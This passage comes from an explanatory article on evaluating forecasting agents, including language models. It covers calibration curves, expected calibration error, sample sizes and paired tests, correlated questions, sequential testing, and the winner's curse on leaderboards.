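| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 14 | 5–16 |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 11 | 6–16 |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 12 | 10–22 |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 12 | 14–25 |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 21 | 13–23 |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 13 | 14–22 |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 11 | 11–16 |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 14 | 17–20 |

Four bins fall outside their ranges, and a calibrated agent would rarely have more than one. More events happened in the lowest bin than the agent forecast, and fewer in the highest, so the forecasts look overconfident at both ends. The dip between the 60–70% and 70–80% bins means little, because luck could easily have produced it.

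### Expected calibration error

Many papers reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error or ECE. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert o_k - p_k \rvert$$

The symbols are the same as in Murphy's formula, which squares the same gaps, and $p_k$ is the bin's mean forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECE of 0.120, or 12 percentage points.

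Luck inflates the ECE just as it inflates Murphy's term, so even a calibrated agent's ECE is above zero, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. The size of this bias can be worked out. In a bin of $n$ forecasts near $p$, the observed share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Luck follows roughly a bell curve, for which the average distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. For ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.397. If the bins hold equal numbers of forecasts, a calibrated agent's ECE is therefore about

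$$0.80 \times \frac{0.397}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.32}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Luck alone would give an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 forecasts (ten in each bin) and about 0.03 with 1,000 (100 in each bin). For Claude's 300 forecasts, it would give about 0.06, half the measured value.

So an ECE of 0.10 can come from a perfectly calibrated agent with a short record or a badly calibrated one with a long record. Using fewer bins reduces the bias, for example to about 0.07 for 100 forecasts in five bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible if the number of forecasts grows faster than the number of bins.

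But wide bins can hide real errors. If events forecast at 61% happen 69% of the time and events forecast at 69% happen 61% of the time, a 60–70% bin holding equal numbers of each shows no error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that, with unlimited data, binning always underestimates the error.

The simulations for the consistency bars also give the right baseline for judging a particular record's ECE. The scorer calculates the ECE in each simulation and checks whether the agent's actual ECE is higher than nearly all the simulated values.

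### Confidence in an answer is not the probability of Yes

Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, the worst of the five models. Its curve looks very poor, since of the 104 events it forecast at 96% on average, only 34% happened. But the model gave just one forecast below 50%. About 40% of the questions resolved Yes, so a model that predicted Yes nearly every time would have been right about 40% of the time, but GPT-5.2's answers were right 65% of the time.

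The likely explanation is that Nel asked for an answer and the probability of Yes, but GPT-5.2 often gave its confidence in its answer instead. A response of "No, 95%" would then be plotted as a 95% forecast of Yes. In another of Nel's tables, the model was wrong on 28% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, which is overconfident but far from disastrous. A few of Claude's forecasts may have the same problem, because counting its forecasts above 50% as Yes gives a hit rate of 66%, while Nel reports 69%.

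*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) probably contains the same mistake. It reports that GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40 on 25 geopolitical questions. If the model's probabilities matched its answers, its Brier score could be at most 0.34, because each of the 22 correct answers would add at most 0.25 to the total squared error and each of the three wrong ones at most 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answers No to a tariff question with a confidence of 0.85. Scoring that confidence as a probability of Yes gives a squared error of 0.72 instead of 0.02.

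Scorers can avoid this by asking only for the probability of Yes. If an agent also gives an answer, a script can flag every No that comes with a probability above 50%.

### Choosing the bins

**Equal-width bins**, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, are easy to read, but some may be nearly empty. If an agent with 100 questions puts 40 forecasts below 10%, it may have only two or three in some of the middle bins. The choice of bins can also change the curve's shape. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three curves look drastically different.

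**Equal-count bins** base each point on the same number of forecasts. With 100 questions, five bins of 20 are more informative than ten bins of ten, but even with 20 forecasts, a calibrated agent's 70% point can fall anywhere from 50% to 90%. Dimitriadis and colleagues found these bins unstable too, usually because many forecasts had the same value. If an agent gives 5% on 23 questions, bins of 20 have to split those identical forecasts across bins.

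**The isotonic method** needs no bins chosen in advance. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Where the record shows the opposite, an algorithm pools neighbouring forecasts until the curve no longer falls. Suppose an agent makes eight forecasts:

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
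| Outcome | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isotonic curve | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The Yes at 30% comes before two Nos, so the algorithm pools all three questions, one of which resolved Yes. It does the same with the questions at 70% and 80%. Two people who use this method on the same record will always get the same curve. With 100 questions, the curve is typically a staircase with a few uneven steps.

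The steps at the ends can still be misleading. In the example, a single event brings the curve to 100%. The method also fits chance variation in the record, so even a calibrated agent's curve will stray from the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues add consistency bands for this reason.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the method works less well if the true curve slopes downward at any point. For GPT-5.2's bins above 50%, the method would draw one flat line at 40% and hide the drop at the top of the scale. That drop was one of the signs that the numbers weren't probabilities of Yes.

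With 100 questions, the isotonic curve or five equal-count bins are reasonable choices, and neither can reveal more than a large, simple fault.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Suppose an agent says 1% for events that happen 3% of the time. Over 100 such forecasts, three events would happen on average, instead of one. But if the true rate were 1%, three or more events would still happen about 8% of the time, and at the actual rate of 3%, one or none would happen about 19% of the time.

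A scorer needs about 260 forecasts of 1% to distinguish fairly reliably between a calibrated agent and a faulty one whose 1% events happen 3% of the time. If the scorer flags an agent when six or more of those 260 events happen, it will flag the calibrated agent 5% of the time and the faulty agent 79% of the time. If only one forecast in ten is that low, the scorer needs about 2,600 questions in total. The same numbers apply to forecasts of 99% when the true rate is 97%.

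An ordinary curve would hide this fault even with enough data, because the 0–10% bin mixes forecasts of 1% and 9%, and a gap of two percentage points is barely visible. Users who care about rare events need narrower bins at the ends, such as 0–2% and 2–5%, or a separate count for each commonly used probability.

### Curves measured in 2025 and 2026

Several studies found that forecasts lean towards Yes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' forecasts were too high by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, since some questions had resolved as early as 2019.

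Claude's curve in this study spikes at 50–60%, where every event happened. Spiro notes that only three questions fell into that bin. If each had a 55% chance, all three would resolve Yes about one time in six.

The models Bosse and colleagues tested had the same bias. One possible reason is that many of the questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and these almost always resolved No.

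Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) got a different result for football. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, they had four agents with web search forecast all 104 matches. All four looked underconfident, because the outcomes they considered most likely happened more often than they had forecast. The curves use only those outcomes, so they can't show whether the agents lean towards Yes.

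The betting market showed a similar pattern. Teams with a market probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78% of the time. The agents' probabilities closely followed the market's, so the four curves are not independent evidence, and the pattern may only reflect a tournament with few upsets. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the football forecasts of seven models and found curves that broadly followed the diagonal, with no consistent bias.

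The largest error is in a model's forecasts of its own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. An audit left 87 of these. The model's average forecast for them was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. Its curve lies far below the diagonal in every bin, although the top bin holds only one problem. Part of the gap may come from selection, because keeping only problems with high estimates favours those the model overestimated.

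The table compares the reported ECEs with rough estimates of what luck alone would produce.

| Study | Forecasts per model | Reported ECE | ECE from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nel, Claude Opus 4.5 | 300 | 0.120 | 0.06 |
| Spiro, three models | 568 | 0.079–0.149 | 0.04 |
| Ding and colleagues, four agents | 104 | 0.068–0.116 | 0.09 |
| Karkar and Chopra, each topic without news | 25 | 0.09–0.49 | 0.20 |
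| Khaitan and colleagues | 87 | 0.513 | 0.08 |

Ding and colleagues rank their agents by ECE, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Claude Opus 4.8 last. But all four values are close to what calibrated agents would get on so few matches, so the ranking is weak evidence that one agent is better calibrated than another.

### Opposite errors that cancel

An agent can be miscalibrated on individual topics even when its overall curve lies on the diagonal. Suppose it gives 70% to 50 economic events, of which 45 happen, and to 50 political events, of which 25 happen. The pooled point is on the diagonal because 70 of the 100 events happened. But if the agent were calibrated on each topic, usually between 28 and 41 of the 50 events would happen, and both counts fall outside that range. A user who asks only about politics would get forecasts 20 points too high.

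Errors also cancel out in Spiro's data on Metaculus's human forecasters. On questions that resolved after November 2022, the crowd's forecasts were 17 points too high on health, 8 points too low on technology and 6.5 points too low on geopolitics. They were slightly too high on economics and society. Averaged over all 59 questions, the error was only about half a point. The errors on single topics may be luck, since there were six questions on health and eight on technology.

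Drawing a separate curve for each topic would reveal such errors but requires many more questions. If a record of 500 questions is split evenly over five topics and ten bins, each point rests on only ten questions. A calibrated agent's 70% point could then again fall anywhere from 40% to 100%.

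## How many resolved questions a claim of skill needs

An agent's average Brier score uses every question in its record, so luck affects it less than it affects a single point on a calibration curve. But over a few hundred questions, luck can shift the average by more than the gap between two good agents.

### The standard error of an average score

The standard error estimates how much an average score would vary if someone repeated the test with new questions of the same kind:

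$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 with a standard error of 0.0097, so its interval runs from 0.116 to 0.154. GPT-4.1 scored 0.154, and its interval runs from 0.127 to 0.181. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

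$$\sqrt{0.0097^2 + 0.0139^2} \approx 0.017$$

That is nearly as large as the difference itself, 0.019, so on this calculation o3's lead could easily be luck.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The confidence interval therefore describes how the agent would do on more questions from that pool. If the agent was tested on elections, the interval doesn't cover how it would do on company earnings.

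### Comparing two agents on the same questions

The calculation for o3 and GPT-4.1 ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. When an unlikely event happens, most agents get a bad score on it, which says little about which of them is better. Subtracting one agent's squared error from the other's on each question removes much of this shared luck. In this made-up example, agent A does better on four questions out of five:

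| Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared error | B's squared error | Paired difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 70% | 0.040 | 0.090 | −0.050 |
| No | 10% | 20% | 0.010 | 0.040 | −0.030 |
| Yes | 30% | 25% | 0.490 | 0.563 | −0.073 |
| No | 60% | 65% | 0.360 | 0.423 | −0.063 |
| Yes | 90% | 95% | 0.010 | 0.003 | +0.008 |

The agents' squared errors have standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.25, mostly because both agents' forecasts were far from the outcomes on the third and fourth questions. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.03. The standard error of the average difference is 0.03 divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

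The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two agents' squared errors. If those errors have equal variance, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a fraction $\rho$. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, the correlation averaged 0.62 across pairs of models on the more recent questions, and 0.75 among the four Claude models. At 0.75, a paired comparison needs a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one. In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), two closely related models had a correlation of 0.969, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about a quarter of the standard error of either score.

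Comparing two models on the same questions, question by question, can reveal a difference that their separate intervals don't show. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183, with an interval from 0.173 to 0.193, and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. The intervals overlap, but the paired difference was 0.009 in favour of the older model, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. For o3 and GPT-4.1, a correlation of 0.62 between their scores would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.017 to 0.011, but o3's lead would still be uncertain.

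The bootstrap produces an interval without the formula. A computer draws $n$ questions at random from the record, allowing repeats, and averages their paired differences. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Both agents' scores on a question have to be drawn together, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since the formula works there.

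The bootstrap can also test whether the gap between two forecasters is significant. *AIA Forecaster* first subtracts the average gap from every paired difference, which creates an artificial record on which the two forecasters are equally good. It then draws 10,000 samples from that record to measure the gaps that chance alone produces. The real gap is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the samples show a gap at least as large.

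Language models also add noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where answers are either right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

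Running an agent five times on 100 questions still gives a sample of 100 questions. When Turtel and colleagues bootstrapped their results, they kept all five of a model's forecasts for a question together. If the five forecasts are instead averaged before scoring, the score describes an agent that runs five times per question. Its squared error is never higher than the average squared error of the five separate forecasts.

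### The sample-size formula

A developer can estimate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Suppose one agent's true Brier score is better than another's by $d$, and $s$ is now the standard deviation of the paired differences. A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result, known as the power of the test, to 80%. The true gap therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

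$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

When ForecastBench's researchers proposed the Brier Index, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017. With $s = 0.15$, detecting a gap that size takes (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.017)², or about 610 questions. This value of $s$ is realistic, since the intervals that Li and colleagues published imply values between about 0.13 and 0.21, and those of Turtel and colleagues imply about 0.15.

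| Standard deviation of paired differences | Questions for a gap of 0.01 | Questions for a gap of 0.017 | Questions for a gap of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 196 | 68 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 784 | 271 | 87 |
| 0.15 | 1,764 | 610 | 196 |
| 0.20 | 3,136 | 1,085 | 348 |

Doubling $s$ quadruples the number of questions needed, and so does halving the gap. The value of $s$ depends mainly on how far apart the two agents' forecasts are. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, luck contributes at most 0.10 to $s$. Two versions of the same agent may differ by much less. The smaller $s$ reduces the number of questions needed, but the gap between them is usually smaller too, which increases it.

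A test with too few questions also exaggerates the gaps it finds. With $s = 0.15$ and 100 questions, the standard error is 0.015, so only a measured gap of 0.029 or more is significant. An agent that is truly better by 0.017 would reach that threshold about one time in five, and its measured lead would then be at least 70% too large.

### How often the worse forecaster wins

MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* asks how many questions it takes for skill to outweigh luck. The model compares an ordinary forecaster with a "savant" who knows the true probability of every event. If an event has a true probability $p$, the forecaster says $q$, and $X$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the squared error splits into three parts:

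$$(q - X)^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 + (1-2q)(X-p)$$

The first two parts add up to the expected score, which includes the penalty $(q-p)^2$ for a wrong probability. The third is luck, which averages out to zero over many questions but can help or hurt the forecaster on any one question.

In MacKay's example, every event has a 50% chance and the forecaster is off by 10 points, for instance by always saying 60%. The savant always says 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster's score is worse by 0.01 per question on average, but its standard deviation on a single question, due to luck, is 0.1, ten times as large.

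Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of average luck shrinks to 0.01, equal to the penalty. The forecaster then beats the savant whenever luck is more than one standard deviation in its favour, which happens about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, luck must be more than two standard deviations in its favour, which happens about 2% of the time.

A forecaster who always says 60% wins on a set of 100 questions if more than 55 of the events happen. The exact chance of that is 13.6%, with another 4.8% chance of a tie at 55. The 16% comes from a bell curve approximation.

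The two forecasters are hardest to tell apart when events have a 50% chance. If every event had a 10% chance and the forecaster said 20%, the penalty would still be 0.01, but the standard deviation due to luck would be only 0.06. The forecaster would then beat the savant about 5% of the time over 100 questions.

Being ahead is also much easier than having a significant lead. In the 50% example, $s$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.01, so the savant would be ahead 84% of the time after 100 questions but would need 784 for an 80% chance of a significant lead.

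*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, uses a wider range of events. It draws true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, gives them to a perfect forecaster, and adds random noise for the others. In contests of 50 independent questions, scored with the log score, a forecaster who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average beats the perfect forecaster 24% of the time. A forecaster with twice as much noise wins 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster's lead is significant in fewer than half of the simulations.

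When a reader asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions can't reveal it, the simulation's author replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter. The error may not matter to someone who uses a forecast once, but an insurer that prices thousands of policies with the same agent would pay for it each time.

Real contests have similar problems. In 2018, 57 participants, some of them statistical models, forecast all 64 matches of the men's football World Cup in an online contest. Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, then simulated the tournament 100,000 times, treating the contest winner's probabilities as the true ones. This made the winner the best forecaster by construction, but it came first in only 28% of the simulations. The contest would have needed about 576 matches to give it a 95% chance of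 winning. Winning was hard partly because it had to beat 56 rivals at once.

MacKay won the York department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

### Correlated questions

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. If a record contains ten questions about one election, a surprising result can affect all ten. The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

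$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in each group, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the paired differences of two questions in the same group. With 200 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 200/3.7, or about 54. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 105, and a correlation of 0.6 gives about 31.

Adding questions about the same events helps very little. With 20 groups and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 67, however many each group has. A developer who needs 610 independent questions would need about 2,260 if they came in groups of ten, so it is better to look for new events.

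In practice, nobody knows the correlation in advance. A clustered standard error estimates its effect from the record itself. Miller gives a version for paired differences:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the paired difference on question $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average over all questions, and $c$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations within each group and then squares each group's total. Positive and negative deviations tend to cancel out if the questions in a group are unrelated, but if the deviations mostly have the same sign, the totals are larger and the standard error grows.

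Suppose there are two groups of two questions, with deviations of +0.1 and +0.1 in the first and −0.1 and −0.1 in the second. Squaring each deviation and then adding gives 0.04. Adding the deviations within each group before squaring gives 0.2² + (−0.2)² = 0.08, so the standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

The correction can be much larger in real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

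A bootstrap can account for groups by drawing whole groups instead of single questions. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) does this with nine families of questions, keeping all the translations and repeats of a question together. But with so few groups, both the clustered formula and the bootstrap tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

The scorer also has to decide which questions to treat as related. Markets on the same match or election clearly are. A war can affect questions about oil prices, shipping and sanctions all at once, even though they may look unrelated beforehand. Metaculus gave some questions in its bot tournament less weight to offset possible correlations, according to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. This stops one event from dominating the average, but the interval still has to allow for any remaining correlation.

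### One election can decide a season

Paleka and colleagues describe an extreme case. A hidden coin flip, which could stand for an election, determines whether every event in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. An honest agent that doesn't know the result forecasts 50% each time. Another agent bets on the two-thirds result and always forecasts 67%.

| | Brier score if the bet is right | Brier score if the bet is wrong | Average |
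|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Betting agent | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |

The betting agent is worse on average but wins half the time. Adding questions makes the result more misleading. With 1,000 questions, an ordinary paired test would almost always show a highly significant difference, and half the time that difference would favour the betting agent. Clustered standard errors can't fix this, because all 1,000 questions depend on the same coin flip and so form a single cluster.

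Paleka and colleagues recommend testing agents over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods, so that a given election is still undecided in only one of them. An event like the Covid-19 pandemic could still affect nearly every question in its period. Recalculating the scores without the questions that depend on the largest event shows whether the agents' ranking depends on that event.

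### "No significant difference" is not equality

A test can fail to find a difference because the agents are equally good or because it has too few questions. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd. Li and colleagues note that the test had only 31 questions, and Lu points out that this limited its statistical power. With $s = 0.15$, a test of 31 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 0.075. That is more than four times superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench, so the crowd could have been clearly better without the test detecting it.

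A claim of equality needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest gap that wouldn't matter to users, and checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the paired difference must lie within the margin. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% error at each end.

Suppose the margin is 0.01. The following results show why significance and equivalence are separate questions:

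| Paired difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.030 to 0.034 | No | Not shown |
| 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | No | Yes |
| 0.006 | 0.003 to 0.009 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.015 to 0.045 | Yes | No |

In the third row, one agent is almost certainly better, but by too little to matter. Small tests usually produce the result in the first row, which supports no claim about whether the agents are equally good.

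In the Polymarket test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,152 questions, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.011. The two models are equivalent if the margin is 0.02, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is 0.005, because the interval extends beyond it. The tester therefore has to state the margin before seeing the results, or they could pick one just wide enough to show equivalence.

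Equivalence usually takes more questions than people expect. If two agents are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing it within a margin $M$ requires about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.93\,s}{M}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.15$, that is about 480 questions for a margin of 0.02 and 1,930 for a margin of 0.01.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a check on the method itself, comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference to find. A forecasting developer could do the same by running one agent twice and treating the runs as two agents. If the test often finds a significant difference, something is wrong with the scoring or the standard errors.

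### Checking a live record repeatedly

A live record grows week by week, and whoever keeps it may check it repeatedly and announce a result as soon as the difference becomes statistically significant. This makes false alarms more common, because each check is another chance for the difference to cross the threshold by luck.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, measured the effect of repeated testing in a simulation with two equally good forecasters and 600 questions. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference between them 5% of the time. When the researchers also tested after 150, 300 and 450 questions and stopped at the first significant result, they found a difference 12% of the time. The highest rate in their simulations was 15%.

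The simplest remedy is to plan a few checks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, so the gap has to be at least 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. This works only if nobody adds more checks later.

Sequential tests can be checked after every question. Henzi and Ziegel's test works like a series of bets. Suppose an old agent forecasts 40% and a new one forecasts 60%. The new agent has the better expected Brier score only if the event's true chance is above 50%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The tester starts with an imaginary bankroll of 1 and bets a tenth of it on the event at even odds. The bankroll becomes 1.1 if the event happens and 0.9 if it doesn't.

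If the new agent is no better than the old one, such bets can't make money on average. The chance that the bankroll ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the bankroll reaches 20 and conclude, at the 5% level, that the new agent is better on at least some questions. Statisticians call the size of the bankroll an e-value. If every event in this example had a 60% chance, reaching 20 would take roughly 200 questions.

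In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the test that allows this freedom generally detected real differences less often than an ordinary test with a fixed number of questions. Their test also starts from the strict assumption that the new agent is not better on any question. Choe and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day would eventually disprove this assumption.

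Choe and Ramdas therefore test which forecaster is better on average. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average difference at that point. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but they remain valid whenever a reader checks them.

One application of the method compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. By the end, the interval for the betting odds' advantage in Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027. It took about 10,000 games for the advantage to become clear. Few forecasting agents will ever have a record that long, so a gap this small would usually go undetected.

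Sequential tests exist for calibration too. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, base theirs on e-values.

Forecasting agents pose a further difficulty because their questions overlap in time. In baseball, one game usually ends before the next forecast is due, but an agent may have hundreds of open questions with deadlines months away. Henzi and Ziegel's test can be adapted to such delays, but it then detects fewer real differences.

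Early checks can also favour agents that lean towards Yes. A question such as "Will the company file before December?" can resolve Yes in September, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. The first questions to resolve will therefore include too many that resolve Yes, which makes these agents look better than they are. Sequential tests don't correct this, but the scorer can avoid it by grouping questions by deadline and scoring each group only after its deadline has passed.

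## Picking the best of many agents

Most people who use a leaderboard look for the top-scoring agent, and developers choose among versions of their own agents the same way. An agent reaches the top through a mix of skill and luck, so its score usually overstates its skill.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 100 agents are equally good and each one's average Brier score has a standard error of 0.01, about the same as o3's on Lu's 334 questions. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the top agent will look about 0.025 better than it is. This exaggeration, called the winner's curse, is larger than superforecasters' 0.017 lead on ForecastBench. The best of 10 agents would look about 0.015 better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 0.032.

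These figures assume that the agents' luck is independent. But agents that answer the same questions share some of their luck, and the shared part doesn't affect who wins. If the agents' scores had a correlation of 0.75, as the Claude models' scores did in the Polymarket test, the best of 100 would look only about 0.013 better than it is.

The winner's curse is worst when many agents perform about equally well. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size on 14 language model benchmarks, none about forecasting. They repeatedly redrew a benchmark's tasks at random, picked the new winner each time and measured how far its score on the redrawn tasks exceeded its score on the full set. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, and the correction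 lowers their score by 0.9 points. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

### Shrinking scores towards the group mean

A simpler correction moves every agent's score part of the way towards the group's mean:

$$\text{shrunk score} = \text{mean} + B\,(\text{score} - \text{mean}), \qquad B = \frac{V - SE^2}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the agents' observed scores and $SE$ is the standard error of one score. Luck alone would produce a variance of $SE^2$, so $V - SE^2$ estimates the variance in the agents' true skill. If luck explains all the variation, $B$ is zero and every agent's estimate is the mean.

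The table shows what happens to the best of 100 agents when the mean is 0.180 and the standard error is 0.01.

| Standard deviation of true skill | Standard deviation of observed scores | $B$ | Best agent's typical score | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.180 |
| 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.162 |
| 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.8 | 0.124 | 0.135 |

Shrinking can also change the ranking when some records are shorter than others. Suppose the mean score is 0.180 and the standard deviation of true skill is 0.01. One agent scores 0.140 on 100 questions, with a standard error of 0.02, and another scores 0.155 on 1,600 equally hard questions, with a standard error of 0.005. Shrinking reduces the first agent's lead over the mean to a fifth of its original size and the second's to four fifths, giving adjusted scores of 0.172 and 0.160. The second agent is therefore the better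 choice.

The method assumes that skill roughly follows a bell curve, so it would shrink the score of a real breakthrough in a field of weak agents too far toward the average. If the agents all answered the same questions, the standard error should leave out the luck they share.

### Aldous's tournament paradox

Apart from the winner's curse, the agent with the top score may not be among the most accurate. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Ten questions had a true probability of 5%, ten had 15%, and so on up to 95%. The most accurate contestant knew nearly every probability exactly, the least accurate was off by 30 percentage points, and the others were spread evenly in between. A contestant with an error of 10 points, for example, forecast 10 points too high or too low at random on each question.

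The more accurate of any two contestants usually won. For example, a contestant who was off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

MacKay's example of 100 events, each with a 50% chance, helps explain this. A perfect forecaster always scores 0.25, while a contestant who is off by 10 points averages 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.01. One who is off by 20 points averages 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a field of 300, a few contestants will score about three standard deviations better than expected, which gives 0.23 for either size of error. Nearly perfect forecasters can't score that well because their forecasts are all close to 50%, so luck barely affects their scores.

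The most striking part of the result holds only if some contestants are nearly perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that even the best contestant was off by 10 or 15 points, better forecasters won more often. But the winner was still less likely to be one of the best few forecasters than most people would guess.

The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. As Aldous concedes, real forecasters rely on the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Agents built on the same language model probably share even more of their errors, which makes a weaker agent less likely to win by luck.

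A single tournament of 100 questions is therefore weak evidence that its winner is the best forecaster. The evidence for superforecasters is stronger because it comes from how they performed after they were selected. Aldous quotes a 2015 study that found they stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions, two years in a row.

### How contests reward overconfidence

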